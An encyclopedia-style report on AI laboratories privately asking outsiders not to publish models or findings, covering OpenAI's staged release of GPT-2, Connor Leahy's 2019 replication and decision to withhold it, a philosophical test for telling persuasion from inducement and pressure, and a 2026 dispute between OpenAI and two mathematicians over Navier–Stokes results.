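# Private Persuasion by AI Laboratories: Asking Outsiders to Withhold Models and Findings

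## How AI research is published and why laboratories ask outsiders to hold back

Private persuasion by AI laboratories is the practice of privately asking outsiders not to publish an AI model or a research finding. The requests come from employees of frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The outsiders are students, academics, startups, hobbyists and testing organisations. The best-known case dates from 2019, when Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, built a copy of an OpenAI model, announced that he would publish it, and changed his mind after talking to researchers.

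To see why a company would bother to ask, it helps to know how researchers make AI models and how they normally share them.

### Models, weights and replication

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by running training code, which feeds the network data, checks its predictions and adjusts each weight to make the next prediction slightly better. GPT-2, the text generator that Leahy copied, learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web.

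Running a finished model requires the file of weights and a fairly short program that defines the network's structure. Anyone who has both can use the model or train it further on new material to change how it behaves. The model's makers cannot retract the weights once other people have downloaded them.

An outsider can also replicate a model that a laboratory has described but not released, by building one to match it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews, describes a trained model as roughly the sum of code, data and computing power. Outsiders could feasibly assemble the first two for GPT-2. OpenAI had published a technical paper and some of the code. The data came from public web pages, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company had chosen them by following links with a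 score of at least three on the forum Reddit.

The remaining question was the cost of computing, which Howard (2019) estimated the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so an outsider would need around eighty processors to train it in a month. Renting ten servers at about $5,300 each would cost roughly $50,000, perhaps double after trial and error. An outsider willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. Shevlane's later figure for the rented computing is similar, at $25,000 to $50,000.

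Sums like these would stop most individuals but hardly any companies. Costs also vary by model. Shevlane cites an estimate of about $5 million for the computing behind GPT-3, GPT-2's 2020 successor, and far fewer groups could afford to replicate that model.

### Why researchers publish by default

Machine learning developed as an academic field, and it rewards researchers for sharing their work openly. They build their reputations on short papers, typically about eight pages, at a few large conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Employers ask for such papers in job advertisements, and universities and corporate laboratories consider them when deciding on promotions. Anyone may use a published idea, and its author can demand little more than a citation.

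The field also expects authors to share the software behind the paper. Shevlane explains that this expectation extends to the model's weights when repeating the training would take other people weeks and cost them thousands of dollars. Not everyone complies (Google and Facebook have kept certain datasets in-house), but openness is the default. Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that open code lets researchers check an extraordinary claim instead of trusting whoever made it, and build on earlier work without redoing it.

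Possible harm to society was not a particular consideration in this system before 2019, and hardly anyone in it could stop a release. The 2020 ICML conference accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. More than half came from authors with only academic affiliations, and university departments have little authority to tell a researcher not to publish.

A laboratory that withholds a model controls only its own copy. If ten other groups can build an equivalent, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of publishing it, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Persuading one group to withhold for certain raises that chance only to about 39%. These numbers are made up, and real groups do not decide independently, because they watch one another and a single publication removes much of the reason for the others to hold back. But the example shows why withholding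 depends on other people, and why persuading one group may not reduce the chance of publication very much.

### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose full version had 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper, a program for generating text, and a small version of the model that was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), this was the first time a major research organisation was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

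OpenAI's stated reason was its fear that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

Staff had a further motive, which is clearer in Shevlane's interviews. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls by the pseudonym Cameron, described the decision as partly symbolic. Cameron argued that progress was fast, and that researchers would not be ready when the stakes were high unless they started changing their publishing habits while the stakes still seemed very low. In January 2019 Google researchers had blogged about a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. This added some urgency, because Cameron and others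 at OpenAI took it as a sign that someone else would soon release something similar in the usual way.

An outsider could accept one of these reasons and reject the other. The misuse argument failed if GPT-2 was harmless, but the argument about habits did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

In May 2019 OpenAI recast what had looked like a refusal to publish the full GPT-2 model as staged release, which meant publishing smaller versions first and larger ones later while watching for misuse. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. During those nine months its staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and four outside research organisations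 studied the model, including its possible misuse and ways to detect its output. What they learned from the smaller versions was supposed to inform the decision about releasing the next larger one.

Many researchers objected, mainly on the grounds that withholding a model damaged open research and did little for safety, because others could rebuild it. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the move "slows down the research community without actually having a real long-term safety impact". Zhang thought the secrecy could even backfire, because people are harder to deceive with fake text when they know it can be generated, as happened with doctored photographs once Photoshop became widely known. Still, Zhang was willing to accept a short delay for an especially dangerous model if the laboratory committed to a release date.

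Critics also complained a good deal about hype. Shevlane attributes this to two things: a laboratory that calls its model dangerously new is in effect also claiming a breakthrough, and academics already suspected company laboratories of taking more than their share of credit.

Withholding the full GPT-2 model had real drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) gives the example of a doctor at Imperial College London who needed only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts, and who could have done so much earlier if OpenAI had published the whole model at once. An October 2019 article in Lawfare warned that closed publication favours large research institutions over small ones, though it credited OpenAI with reducing this effect by sharing the model with selected partners.

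OpenAI had already conceded the factual core of the complaint about safety when it acknowledged in its February post that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It claimed only that withholding the model would reduce the number of people initially able to do so and give people more time to discuss the consequences. The dispute was therefore about how useful a delay would be, and Howard ended up undecided. Howard guessed that it would take a couple of months for anyone to succeed and thought that time would be useful, much as computer-security researchers give people time to prepare before publishing the details of a flaw. But Howard also thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government, which could easily find $100,000, while the small organisations that might help with defence could not.

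The critics were right that outsiders could copy GPT-2. Whether copying would defeat the delay depended on what the people who made copies did with them, since a replica sitting on a student's hard drive does no more harm than the original on OpenAI's. OpenAI could try to influence what these people did by talking to them.

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is equally consistent with the precaution having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous.

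Laboratories have continued to withhold models, usually by other means. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) counts GPT-3 as OpenAI's second break with the field's norms, because the company never published the weights and instead sold access through an interface. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the company's written safety policy did not require this restriction. Two months later Anthropic released a public version with safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic still uses this arrangement, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organisations only, while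 the same underlying model is sold to the public, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

### Requests to people outside the company

All of these were decisions that a company made about its own model and announced publicly. Anyone could read the February 2019 post and argue with it, and many people did. Private persuasion concerns other people's work, and the public doesn't see it happen. A laboratory's employee contacts someone who has built a model or found something out and gives them reasons not to publish it.

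It is hard to say how often laboratories privately ask outsiders to hold back. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It added in a footnote that such conversations are difficult because they involve talking candidly about proprietary systems, and because it is unclear whom to approach and what process to follow. The post does not name these groups or say whether OpenAI asked any of them to hold back, so it is only weak evidence of private requests.

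Industry laboratories have more control over their own employees than over outsiders, because they review their researchers' papers before publication and can block them. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, a researcher at the company, to hold off on publishing a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its academic standards, and many onlookers suspected that the company wanted to suppress the subject. Gebru left over the dispute; Shevlane writes that she resigned, while Gebru maintains that Google fired her. A doctoral student whom Shevlane interviewed imagined such an employer saying, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". OpenAI could not make that argument to a student in Munich who did not work for it.

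The charge that requests to outsiders amount to unaccountable governance combines several claims, which may not all be true of the same case. Persuasion means giving reasons and leaving the decision to the other person, which differs from offering money or hinting at a lawsuit, but a single private call could include some of each. One employee changing one student's mind is not obviously governance, though a habit of such calls that researchers come to expect and plan around might be. The requests may also not work if a different group publishes an equivalent model a few weeks later.

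It is unclear who could question a laboratory's staff, judge what they did and impose consequences if their advice were bad or served the company more than the public. The hardest question may be whether laboratories have any right to make these requests. A company that knows more than a student about a model's dangers has a reason to speak up, but it may also profit when there are fewer free copies of its product. Its ability to persuade someone not to publish does not give it the right to decide what other people publish.

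## The 2019 case: a student's copy of GPT-2

People usually summarise the 2019 case as OpenAI talking a student out of publishing a copy of GPT-2. This summary can be checked, because the case is the best documented of its kind. Leahy, the student, published four posts about it within a week, and Shevlane later interviewed both him and the researcher whose argument changed his mind. But much of the evidence is Leahy's testimony, and only participants have described the private calls.

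### Building the copy

In spring 2019 Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he says that he had never used a transformer (the type of neural network GPT-2 uses) or TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. He estimated that the work took about 200 hours, most of it in the university's computer lab in April and May, and he spent €600–800 of his own money on cloud services.

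He estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him 80% of what he needed. It defined the model's structure, and he wrote the code that loaded the data and trained the model. He collected his own text much as OpenAI had.

Google supplied the computing power through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends TPU chips to researchers and startups for free. The programme gave Leahy access before he had mentioned GPT-2. Those chips had too little memory for the full-size model, and he had almost given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask how he was finding the hardware. He sent detailed feedback and mentioned that he was trying to make GPT-2 but would need a full "pod", a large cluster of TPUs. They offered him one. He told Shevlane that he read the email in a lecture and almost fell off his chair. Training took about a week. Leahy valued the computing at around $43,000, in line with other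 estimates of what GPT-2 cost to train.

Leahy did not think he had done anything exceptional. He told Shevlane that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same with the same hardware. Rowan Zellers, who led a team that had just built a similar model for generating fake news, shared Leahy's announcement on Twitter and argued that it reflected badly on OpenAI's staged release if even an undergraduate could copy the model.

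Leahy's motives were mixed. He had admired OpenAI, but he saw its withholding of GPT-2 as corporate greed by "a big entity that's hoarding information". He called himself a curious hacker and distrusted authority. He also thought OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem magical and frightening. He thought this would put off established researchers, who had reputations to protect, but it made the project more attractive to him: "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?"

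### The announcement

Leahy published two posts on 6 June 2019. In the technical one, he said he would release the full model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In the other, an essay of about 11,000 words titled *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, he made his case for releasing it. He opened the essay by asking for arguments that could prove him wrong, gave an email address and Twitter account for sending them, and promised to change course if one convinced him.

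By then he had already publicly released his training code, his instructions for assembling the dataset, and two smaller models. One of these, which he called PrettyBig, was slightly larger than the medium-sized GPT-2 that OpenAI had published in May, and he believed it was the largest GPT-2-type model available to the public. The only open question was whether he would release the weights for the full-size model. Someone with a comparable pod could have run his code to train another model of that size.

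The essay spread well beyond AI researchers. Leahy heard from cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and one of the objections came from a Spanish website about pregnancy and motherhood. He thought most people who replied wanted him to release the model.

### The call with OpenAI

According to Shevlane, Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the essay, and by the next day he was on a Skype call with Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, and Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two of the researchers behind GPT-2. In a later post, Leahy wrote that OpenAI had reached out to him almost immediately, perhaps meaning that it answered his email quickly. If Shevlane has the order right, Leahy started the conversation.

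They talked for about an hour. Leahy explained his thinking, and Clark, as Leahy remembered it, said that OpenAI just wanted to give him information to help him "update" his beliefs. Clark discussed misuse in more detail than OpenAI's February announcement had, and brought up Russia's social media disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy also learned something about how governments and intelligence agencies work. He found it reassuring that OpenAI's staff had argued over the decision much more than their public post suggested.

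In Shevlane's account, nobody from OpenAI explicitly asks Leahy to withhold the model, offers him anything for doing so or threatens him. The tone mattered to Leahy, who had pictured a behemoth but found people who were "just like me", though Clark clearly knew more than he did.

The information made him more worried about misuse, but after the call he was still inclined to release the model.

### Shlegeris's argument about norms

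Leahy then had a call with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which does theoretical work on how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris began by conceding the point that Clark had been defending. He did not think releasing the model would do much direct harm, because a tool for generating babbling text mattered little compared with the far more powerful systems that people may build later. He cared about how researchers would behave once they had built such a system.

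Leahy told Shevlane that he agreed completely and changed his mind at once. On 13 June, a week after the announcement and more than two weeks before his own deadline, he published *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, in which he said he would not release the model.

The argument is roughly that somebody will eventually build an AI system that is dangerous to publish. Its builders will need time to test it, and they are less likely to take that time if they expect competitors to overtake them or colleagues to laugh at them. In 2019 researchers had to expect both; Leahy described the field's default as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". Habits like this change slowly, and mostly by example, so researchers have to practise caution on systems that are probably harmless, as staff at OpenAI had also argued. GPT-2 was the first prominent opportunity to do so. If a student overrode OpenAI's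 caution and people celebrated him, everyone watching would learn that caution achieves nothing and makes you look silly.

Leahy thought his decision was unlikely to matter in this way, but he saw a small chance that the GPT-2 episode would become a case study in how the field's norms formed, and he did not want to be the famous first person to break one. By this reasoning, withholding the model is worthwhile if *pB* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that one person's decision affects later norms, *B* is the benefit of having better norms when a dangerous system arrives, and *C* is the harm to research from having one fewer free model. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will put *B* so high that even a tiny *p* is enough.

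The argument is flawed, or at least risky to rely on, because with a large enough *B* it implies that people should defer to almost any safety concern, including mistaken ones. Leahy did limit it to "reasonable" concerns, in a line that appeared as the key quotation from his post in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research. But someone has to decide which concerns are reasonable, and here the concern came from the company that owned the original model.

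Shah strongly agreed that the most important effect of OpenAI's decision was to start a discussion about safety norms where there had been none, but admitted not knowing whether GPT-2 was dangerous. In the same issue, however, Shah wrote about Zellers's fake-news model and said the field would eventually need norms for making these decisions "rather than always following the precedent set by someone prior". Leahy had no such norm to apply and was following OpenAI's precedent in the hope that it would lead to one.

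Practising on harmless systems could also backfire if researchers remember GPT-2 as a false alarm and take the next warning less seriously. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, acknowledges the problem of timing. Clark compares the decision to trading on financial markets, where you can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. It is unclear whether the episode did more to make caution respectable or to make it look foolish. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-2 as practice through the release of the full model in November 2019. Other groups had already released larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

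Leahy later did something that looks a lot like what he had decided against in 2019. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to replicate GPT-3. According to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, the group published its GPT-Neo models in March 2021 and GPT-J, then the largest open model of the GPT-3 type, in June.

He defended it around 2022 in a podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. He said that he and EleutherAI had never believed everything should be public. He said they released these models so that safety researchers who could not afford to train their own could study them, and because the models were much smaller than GPT-3. He thought OpenAI had done 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, since a government that wanted such a model could now build one. He also repeated that somebody will one day make a truly dangerous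 system and should be able to withhold it.

So he still believed in withholding dangerous systems, but he now judged each model on its own risks and benefits. This position is sensible, but it differs slightly from the one Shlegeris had persuaded him to take, which was to withhold a model that probably wasn't dangerous for the sake of how later, dangerous models would be handled.

### How good the copy was

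On the day he announced his reversal, Leahy also published *Addendum* (2019), which reported that his model was much worse than he had believed. With help from OpenAI he had now compared it properly with the original. The scores are perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(word *i* | the words before it) )

Here *N* is the number of words in the test and *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

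| Test | GPT-2 (full size) | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

The copy's perplexity was more than twice the original's on the first test and over twelve times as high on the second. Leahy did not think its text generation was even as dangerous as that of the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

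Leahy blamed his mistakes on haste. He had let test material get into his training data, used measures whose mathematics he did not understand, and taken his published samples from a version that was only halfway through training. He had also guessed at some settings because he lacked OpenAI's training code, and had replaced the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights with one that needed less memory. He believed the faults would be easy to fix, and Zellers agreed. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data, and that another month and more money would have given far better results.

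Withholding this copy therefore did little to protect the public. Leahy gave two reasons for doing it anyway. Somebody might save computing power by training his weights further, and releasing the model would undercut what he had just written about norms. In a comment under his post, he called the decision mostly symbolic, a signal of good faith for when someone else built a working copy.

### Whether OpenAI talked him out of it

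Much of the usual summary is wrong. OpenAI's staff tried to inform Leahy's decision but did not change it. Someone at a different organisation, which was not in the business of training large language models, changed it, and nothing in Shevlane's account suggests that OpenAI arranged the call. Leahy had also raised the matter publicly himself and asked people to argue with him.

OpenAI still played some part in persuading Leahy. Within a day, the company had put its head of policy and two of its leading researchers on a call with him, an undergraduate, and they told him things they had not told the public. Leahy wrote afterwards that he still stood by most of his first essay but that the arguments had weakened some of his beliefs. Shlegeris may have succeeded partly because Clark had spoken to Leahy first, and OpenAI's own staff agreed with the argument that persuaded him.

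Leahy publicly asked for reasons not to release his model. OpenAI gave him some he found insufficient, and a researcher outside OpenAI gave him one he accepted.

### Argument or attention

In an online discussion soon after the reversal, one sceptic argued that Leahy changed his mind less because of the arguments than because important people had made him feel valued. Leahy had written that he expected OpenAI to ignore him or turn on him. Instead, people with high standing in the field gave him their time and treated his project with respect. The sceptic suspected that if the same argument had reached Leahy as an insult on an anonymous message board, he would have released the model out of spite. The failure of the copy also seemed to fit this explanation, since publishing a bad model would have been embarrassing, while an essay on principled restraint gave him a small place in history.

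Another participant replied that the call with OpenAI counts against this, because friendly people at a famous company had spent an hour talking to Leahy and he still meant to publish. If attention were enough, he would have given in then. He had also replied at length to strangers who had nothing to offer him, some of whom were rude. Leahy said that discovering the failed copy's weakness had pushed him towards releasing it, because most of the safety worries no longer applied.

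The OpenAI call is good evidence but not a clean test. Shlegeris had a better argument than Clark, or at least a different one, but he also came from an institution that Leahy trusted more. Leahy greatly admired MIRI's work and had come to see OpenAI as greedy. Separating the effects of argument and institution would have required Clark to make the argument about norms, or Shlegeris to make the one about disinformation. Shlegeris's argument was also easier to accept, because Leahy could change course without admitting that he had been wrong about GPT-2.

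Leahy's account of his own motives cannot settle the matter, because according to the status explanation, people do not notice such motives in themselves. That makes the explanation very hard to refute, which is a reason to be wary of it. By the end, the sceptic granted that someone probably still had to make the arguments, and the defender granted that respect had mattered. Most likely Leahy listened because of respect and chose what to do because of the argument about norms.

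Whether the student responded mainly to reasons or to prestige matters for other cases too. A laboratory with a weak argument will often fail to persuade outsiders who respond mainly to reasons, as OpenAI did on its first attempt. But if outsiders respond mainly to prestige, well-known researchers can get students to withhold things about as easily with bad arguments as with good ones.

### What publicity did

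People also disagreed about whether Leahy should have gone public at all. One participant in the same discussion thought the cooperative thing to do was to email OpenAI privately, wait a few days for an answer, and post only if none came. To this participant, announcing a release date looked more like an ultimatum.

Others were glad that he had posted his plan publicly. When many people can each publish something on their own, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everybody, a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Asking for objections before acting is a fairly good remedy. Asking publicly also worked here, and a private email probably would not have. The conversation with OpenAI left Leahy unconvinced, and Shlegeris reportedly told a participant in the discussion who asked him that he would not have talked to Leahy without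 the public post.

The critic answered that this was hindsight, because Leahy could not have known that a MIRI researcher would offer a better argument, and he could have published his reasoning after deciding in private. That is true, but the case for publicity does not depend on predicting who will reply. A public post can reach anyone with a relevant argument, including people the author has never heard of, while a private email to OpenAI would have reached only the company whose model Leahy had copied.

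Publicity also let other people judge the decision. Leahy published his reasons for releasing the model, then his reasons for withholding it, and finally the test scores that made him look bad. He discussed the decision again in 2022 on the podcast episode *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment*. If he and OpenAI had settled the matter by email, few other people would have known the model existed.

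## Persuasion, inducement and pressure

OpenAI's call with Leahy is easy to classify as persuasion, because neither he nor Shevlane describes any offers or threats. Other conversations mix persuasion with offers or threats, and people who describe them afterwards tend to label the whole conversation by one part of it, so it is better to classify each statement separately.

Private persuasion is an unpublished attempt to change an outsider's mind about publishing by giving reasons. Inducement is an offer of something the outsider wants, such as access, credit, money or computing power, in return for a publishing decision. Pressure is a stated or implied threat of harm if the outsider publishes.

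To tell persuasion, inducement and pressure apart, it helps to ask whether refusing would leave the outsider worse off than if the laboratory had never asked, and whether the laboratory could state its reasons publicly.

### Worse off than before

Let *B* be the outsider's position if no request had come, *R* the position after refusing and *A* the position after agreeing. Count only the consequences that the laboratory itself would bring about. Then:

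- pressure: *R* < *B*
- inducement: *A* > *B*
- persuasion alone: *R* = *B* = *A*

Suppose a startup is about to publish a model. If a laboratory sends it a memo about how criminals could use the model, that is persuasion. If the laboratory offers $20,000 of computing time for a six-month delay, that is inducement, and the startup is as well off as before if it declines. If the laboratory threatens to close the startup's account if it publishes the model, that is pressure. The laboratory could also combine the offer and the threat, so that the startup would end up worse off than before by refusing and better off by accepting (*R* < *B* < *A*). Philosophers call this combination a "throffer", and some think its force comes mainly from the threat.

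A warning is a form of persuasion. A laboratory employee who tells a startup that journalists will harshly criticize its model is predicting what other people will do. The same statement becomes a threat if the employee plans to call the journalists.

The comparison with a baseline comes from the philosophy of coercion, especially Robert Nozick's 1969 essay. The encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* explains that Nozick thought people coerce others by threatening them, and that a threat makes the consequences of an action worse than they would be in the "normal and expected course of events". Many later philosophers concluded that an offer cannot coerce, since the recipient can decline it and carry on as before.

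It can be hard to say what is normal, though. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick settled such conflicts by using whichever course of events the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Critics have objected to letting the recipient's preference decide.

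A laboratory could do something similar, though far less cruel. Suppose it has promised not to close the accounts of researchers who report flaws in good faith, but routinely closes them anyway. If it then tells a researcher that her account is safe as long as she keeps quiet, it is offering her something it already owed her. *B* should therefore include whatever the laboratory has promised, even if researchers have learned not to expect it.

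Some philosophers define the baseline in much more moral terms than this. Nozick wrote in 1974 that whether people act voluntarily when others limit their choices depends on whether those others had a right to do so. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory also rests on prior moral judgements, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he considered several baselines useful for different purposes. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) objected to treating coercion as an essentially moral concept. With a non-moral account, people can establish whether coercion took place before they agree about justice, which is a good reason to keep the laboratory's rights out of the test. People disagree about whether a laboratory may ask for silence at all, and a definition that assumed the answer would be useless for discussing that question.

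Zimmerman also argued that some offers are coercive. He thought a wage offer is coercive if workers would strongly prefer some other feasible situation and the capitalists are preventing them from having it. Suppose a laboratory keeps its model's weights secret and offers a researcher access if she lets it approve her findings. The offer is coercive by Zimmerman's test, because she would rather have the weights, the laboratory could publish them, and nothing else prevents her from having them.

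Lawrence Alexander objected in 1983 that capitalists could always give their capital away, so Zimmerman's test would make practically every wage offer coercive. The same objection applies to laboratories. They could always publish their weights, so the test would make every conditional offer of access coercive and would not help identify the bad ones. But Zimmerman was right that an offer can look generous merely because the person making it has just removed something better, and this matters in the Navier–Stokes dispute below.

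On Nozick's account, coercion occurs only if the target gives in, as E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* points out. This report's definition of pressure does not require the target to give in, because a laboratory that threatens a researcher behaves just as badly whether or not the threat works.

### Reasons a laboratory could state publicly

The baseline test covers only consequences, not the quality of the reasons. A laboratory could leave *B*, *R* and *A* equal and still mislead a student about how dangerous a model is. Asking whether the laboratory could state its reasons publicly helps with this. Kant proposed this kind of test in 1795, arguing that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it works only while it stays secret.

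If a company would be ashamed to have its reason for a request published, that reason usually serves the company more than the public. When an employee asks a researcher to withhold a paper because it describes a flaw the company has not yet fixed, the company could give that reason to anyone. If the real reason is that the paper would embarrass the company before a product launch, the employee will probably prefer to talk about safety.

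Some good reasons cannot be made fully public. For example, explaining in detail why a flaw is dangerous would help people exploit it. But a laboratory can usually give the general reason straight away ("we are still fixing this") and the details later, so the test should require only that.

A request can pass the publicity test and still be harmful. A company that threatens a lawsuit in a press release is still applying pressure. A company that openly says a rival's free model would cost it money is being honest, but it gives the rival little reason to hold back. Giving a bad reason in private does not make it a threat. The publicity test is mainly useful for judging persuasion, after the baseline test has shown whether the request also involves inducement or pressure.

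### Why a polite request can weigh like pressure

Outsiders often need things from the laboratories they study or compete with. They may use a laboratory's models through a paid account, run experiments on donated computing time, or hope to work there one day. When the laboratory asks them for a favour, even in a friendly email, they have to guess what they might lose by refusing.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A researcher has free access worth $50,000 a year and thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the laboratory will quietly end it if she publishes. Refusing the laboratory's request to withhold her findings then has an expected cost of $2,500. A hobbyist who runs open models at home could refuse the same request at no cost. The laboratory may not intend to punish anyone, but the researcher can't know that, and if her access lapsed she would have trouble proving why.

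Her worry about access is realistic. Fortune (2026) reported complaints in June that Anthropic had limited what its new model, Claude Fable 5, would do for outside AI researchers. Jeremy Howard, who had estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in 2019, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that the model would turn "a bit dumb" on the AI part of Alzheimer's research. These accounts come from critics, and none of them accuses Anthropic of punishing a particular person for publishing. But they show how much a laboratory can affect outsiders' work by changing its own product.

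By the definition above, the researcher's dependence on the laboratory does not turn a request into pressure unless the laboratory states or implies a threat. Her fear is real, but it comes from her situation rather than from anything the employee said. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes most philosophical work since Nozick as "coercee-focused", because it explains coercion through changes in the target's situation, and contrasts this with accounts that centre on the coercer. Both approaches are useful for laboratories, because their control over access exists before they ask anyone for anything, and an employee who knows about it can imply a threat in very few words. "Your computing credits come up for renewal in March" is harmless in an email about invoices but is probably pressure in an email asking someone not to publish.

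Philosophers have also debated whether coercion always requires a particular coercer. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that a single employer can't easily limit a worker's options when many others are hiring, but that the structure of the whole economy might. Competition among AI laboratories gives researchers similar but limited protection. A researcher who needs some capable model can switch suppliers, but one who studies flaws in ChatGPT can get access only from OpenAI.

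A laboratory can easily make its requests less frightening by promising in writing that a refusal will not affect access, funding or job applications, and by having staff who control none of these make them. The promise doesn't fully protect people who refuse, but a breach would at least be visible.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI and two mathematicians fell out over how to announce results about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether the equations can "blow up", or give infinite speeds. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been collaborating in a private capacity on related problems. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations with a smooth outside force can blow up. The Euler equations are a simpler version that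 leaves out friction. They were still trying to make the AI-generated proof readable.

OpenAI gives its account of the timing in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and it set a new internal model to work on the open ones. By 5 September it had a proof of blow-up for Navier–Stokes, also with an outside force. Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours on 3 September. He says the mathematician replied by asking for details "to avoid competing here" and offering computing power. On 6 September Buckmaster spoke twice with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, and another employee.

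Buckmaster published his version the following night. He says OpenAI made two proposals. Under one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result a day later. Under the other, which Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* also reported, Buckmaster would be sole author of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result that acknowledged OpenAI's model had solved it. He says Bubeck twice asked that Alpöge be removed as an author and complained that it would all be simple if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. Buckmaster refused both proposals and said he would go public with what had happened if OpenAI released its result in the way it proposed. He says the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He says Bubeck then told him that if he did not want Bubeck to be nice, "then I don't have to be nice", a remark Live Science's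 *Why would you ruin your career?* also reports.

Bubeck at first called the allegations "false and inflammatory". TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports his later, fuller answer. He says he got in touch to coordinate the releases and recognise the pair's priority. His first message to Alpöge, which he confirmed as genuine, promised the pair all the academic credit. He expected them to have solved Navier–Stokes and learned on the call that they had solved Euler. The participants then discussed options, including making Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck says he remarked in that discussion that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", because he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to author OpenAI's work. He says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work.

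Bubeck also says that the call turned hostile and that Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Bubeck asked why anyone would risk a career over them, retracted the remark immediately, and has since apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that everyone involved on the company's side "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". OpenAI says it offered to show the mathematicians all its prompts and, later, the proof. No independent body has tested either account.

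Both versions include an offer of authorship to Buckmaster, a preference for leaving Alpöge off a paper, and a remark about a career. They differ about which paper. Live Science says it was the one the pair were preparing, which Bubeck denies. In Buckmaster's account of the second proposal, the paper he would have written alone was about OpenAI's result, which is consistent with Bubeck's denial.

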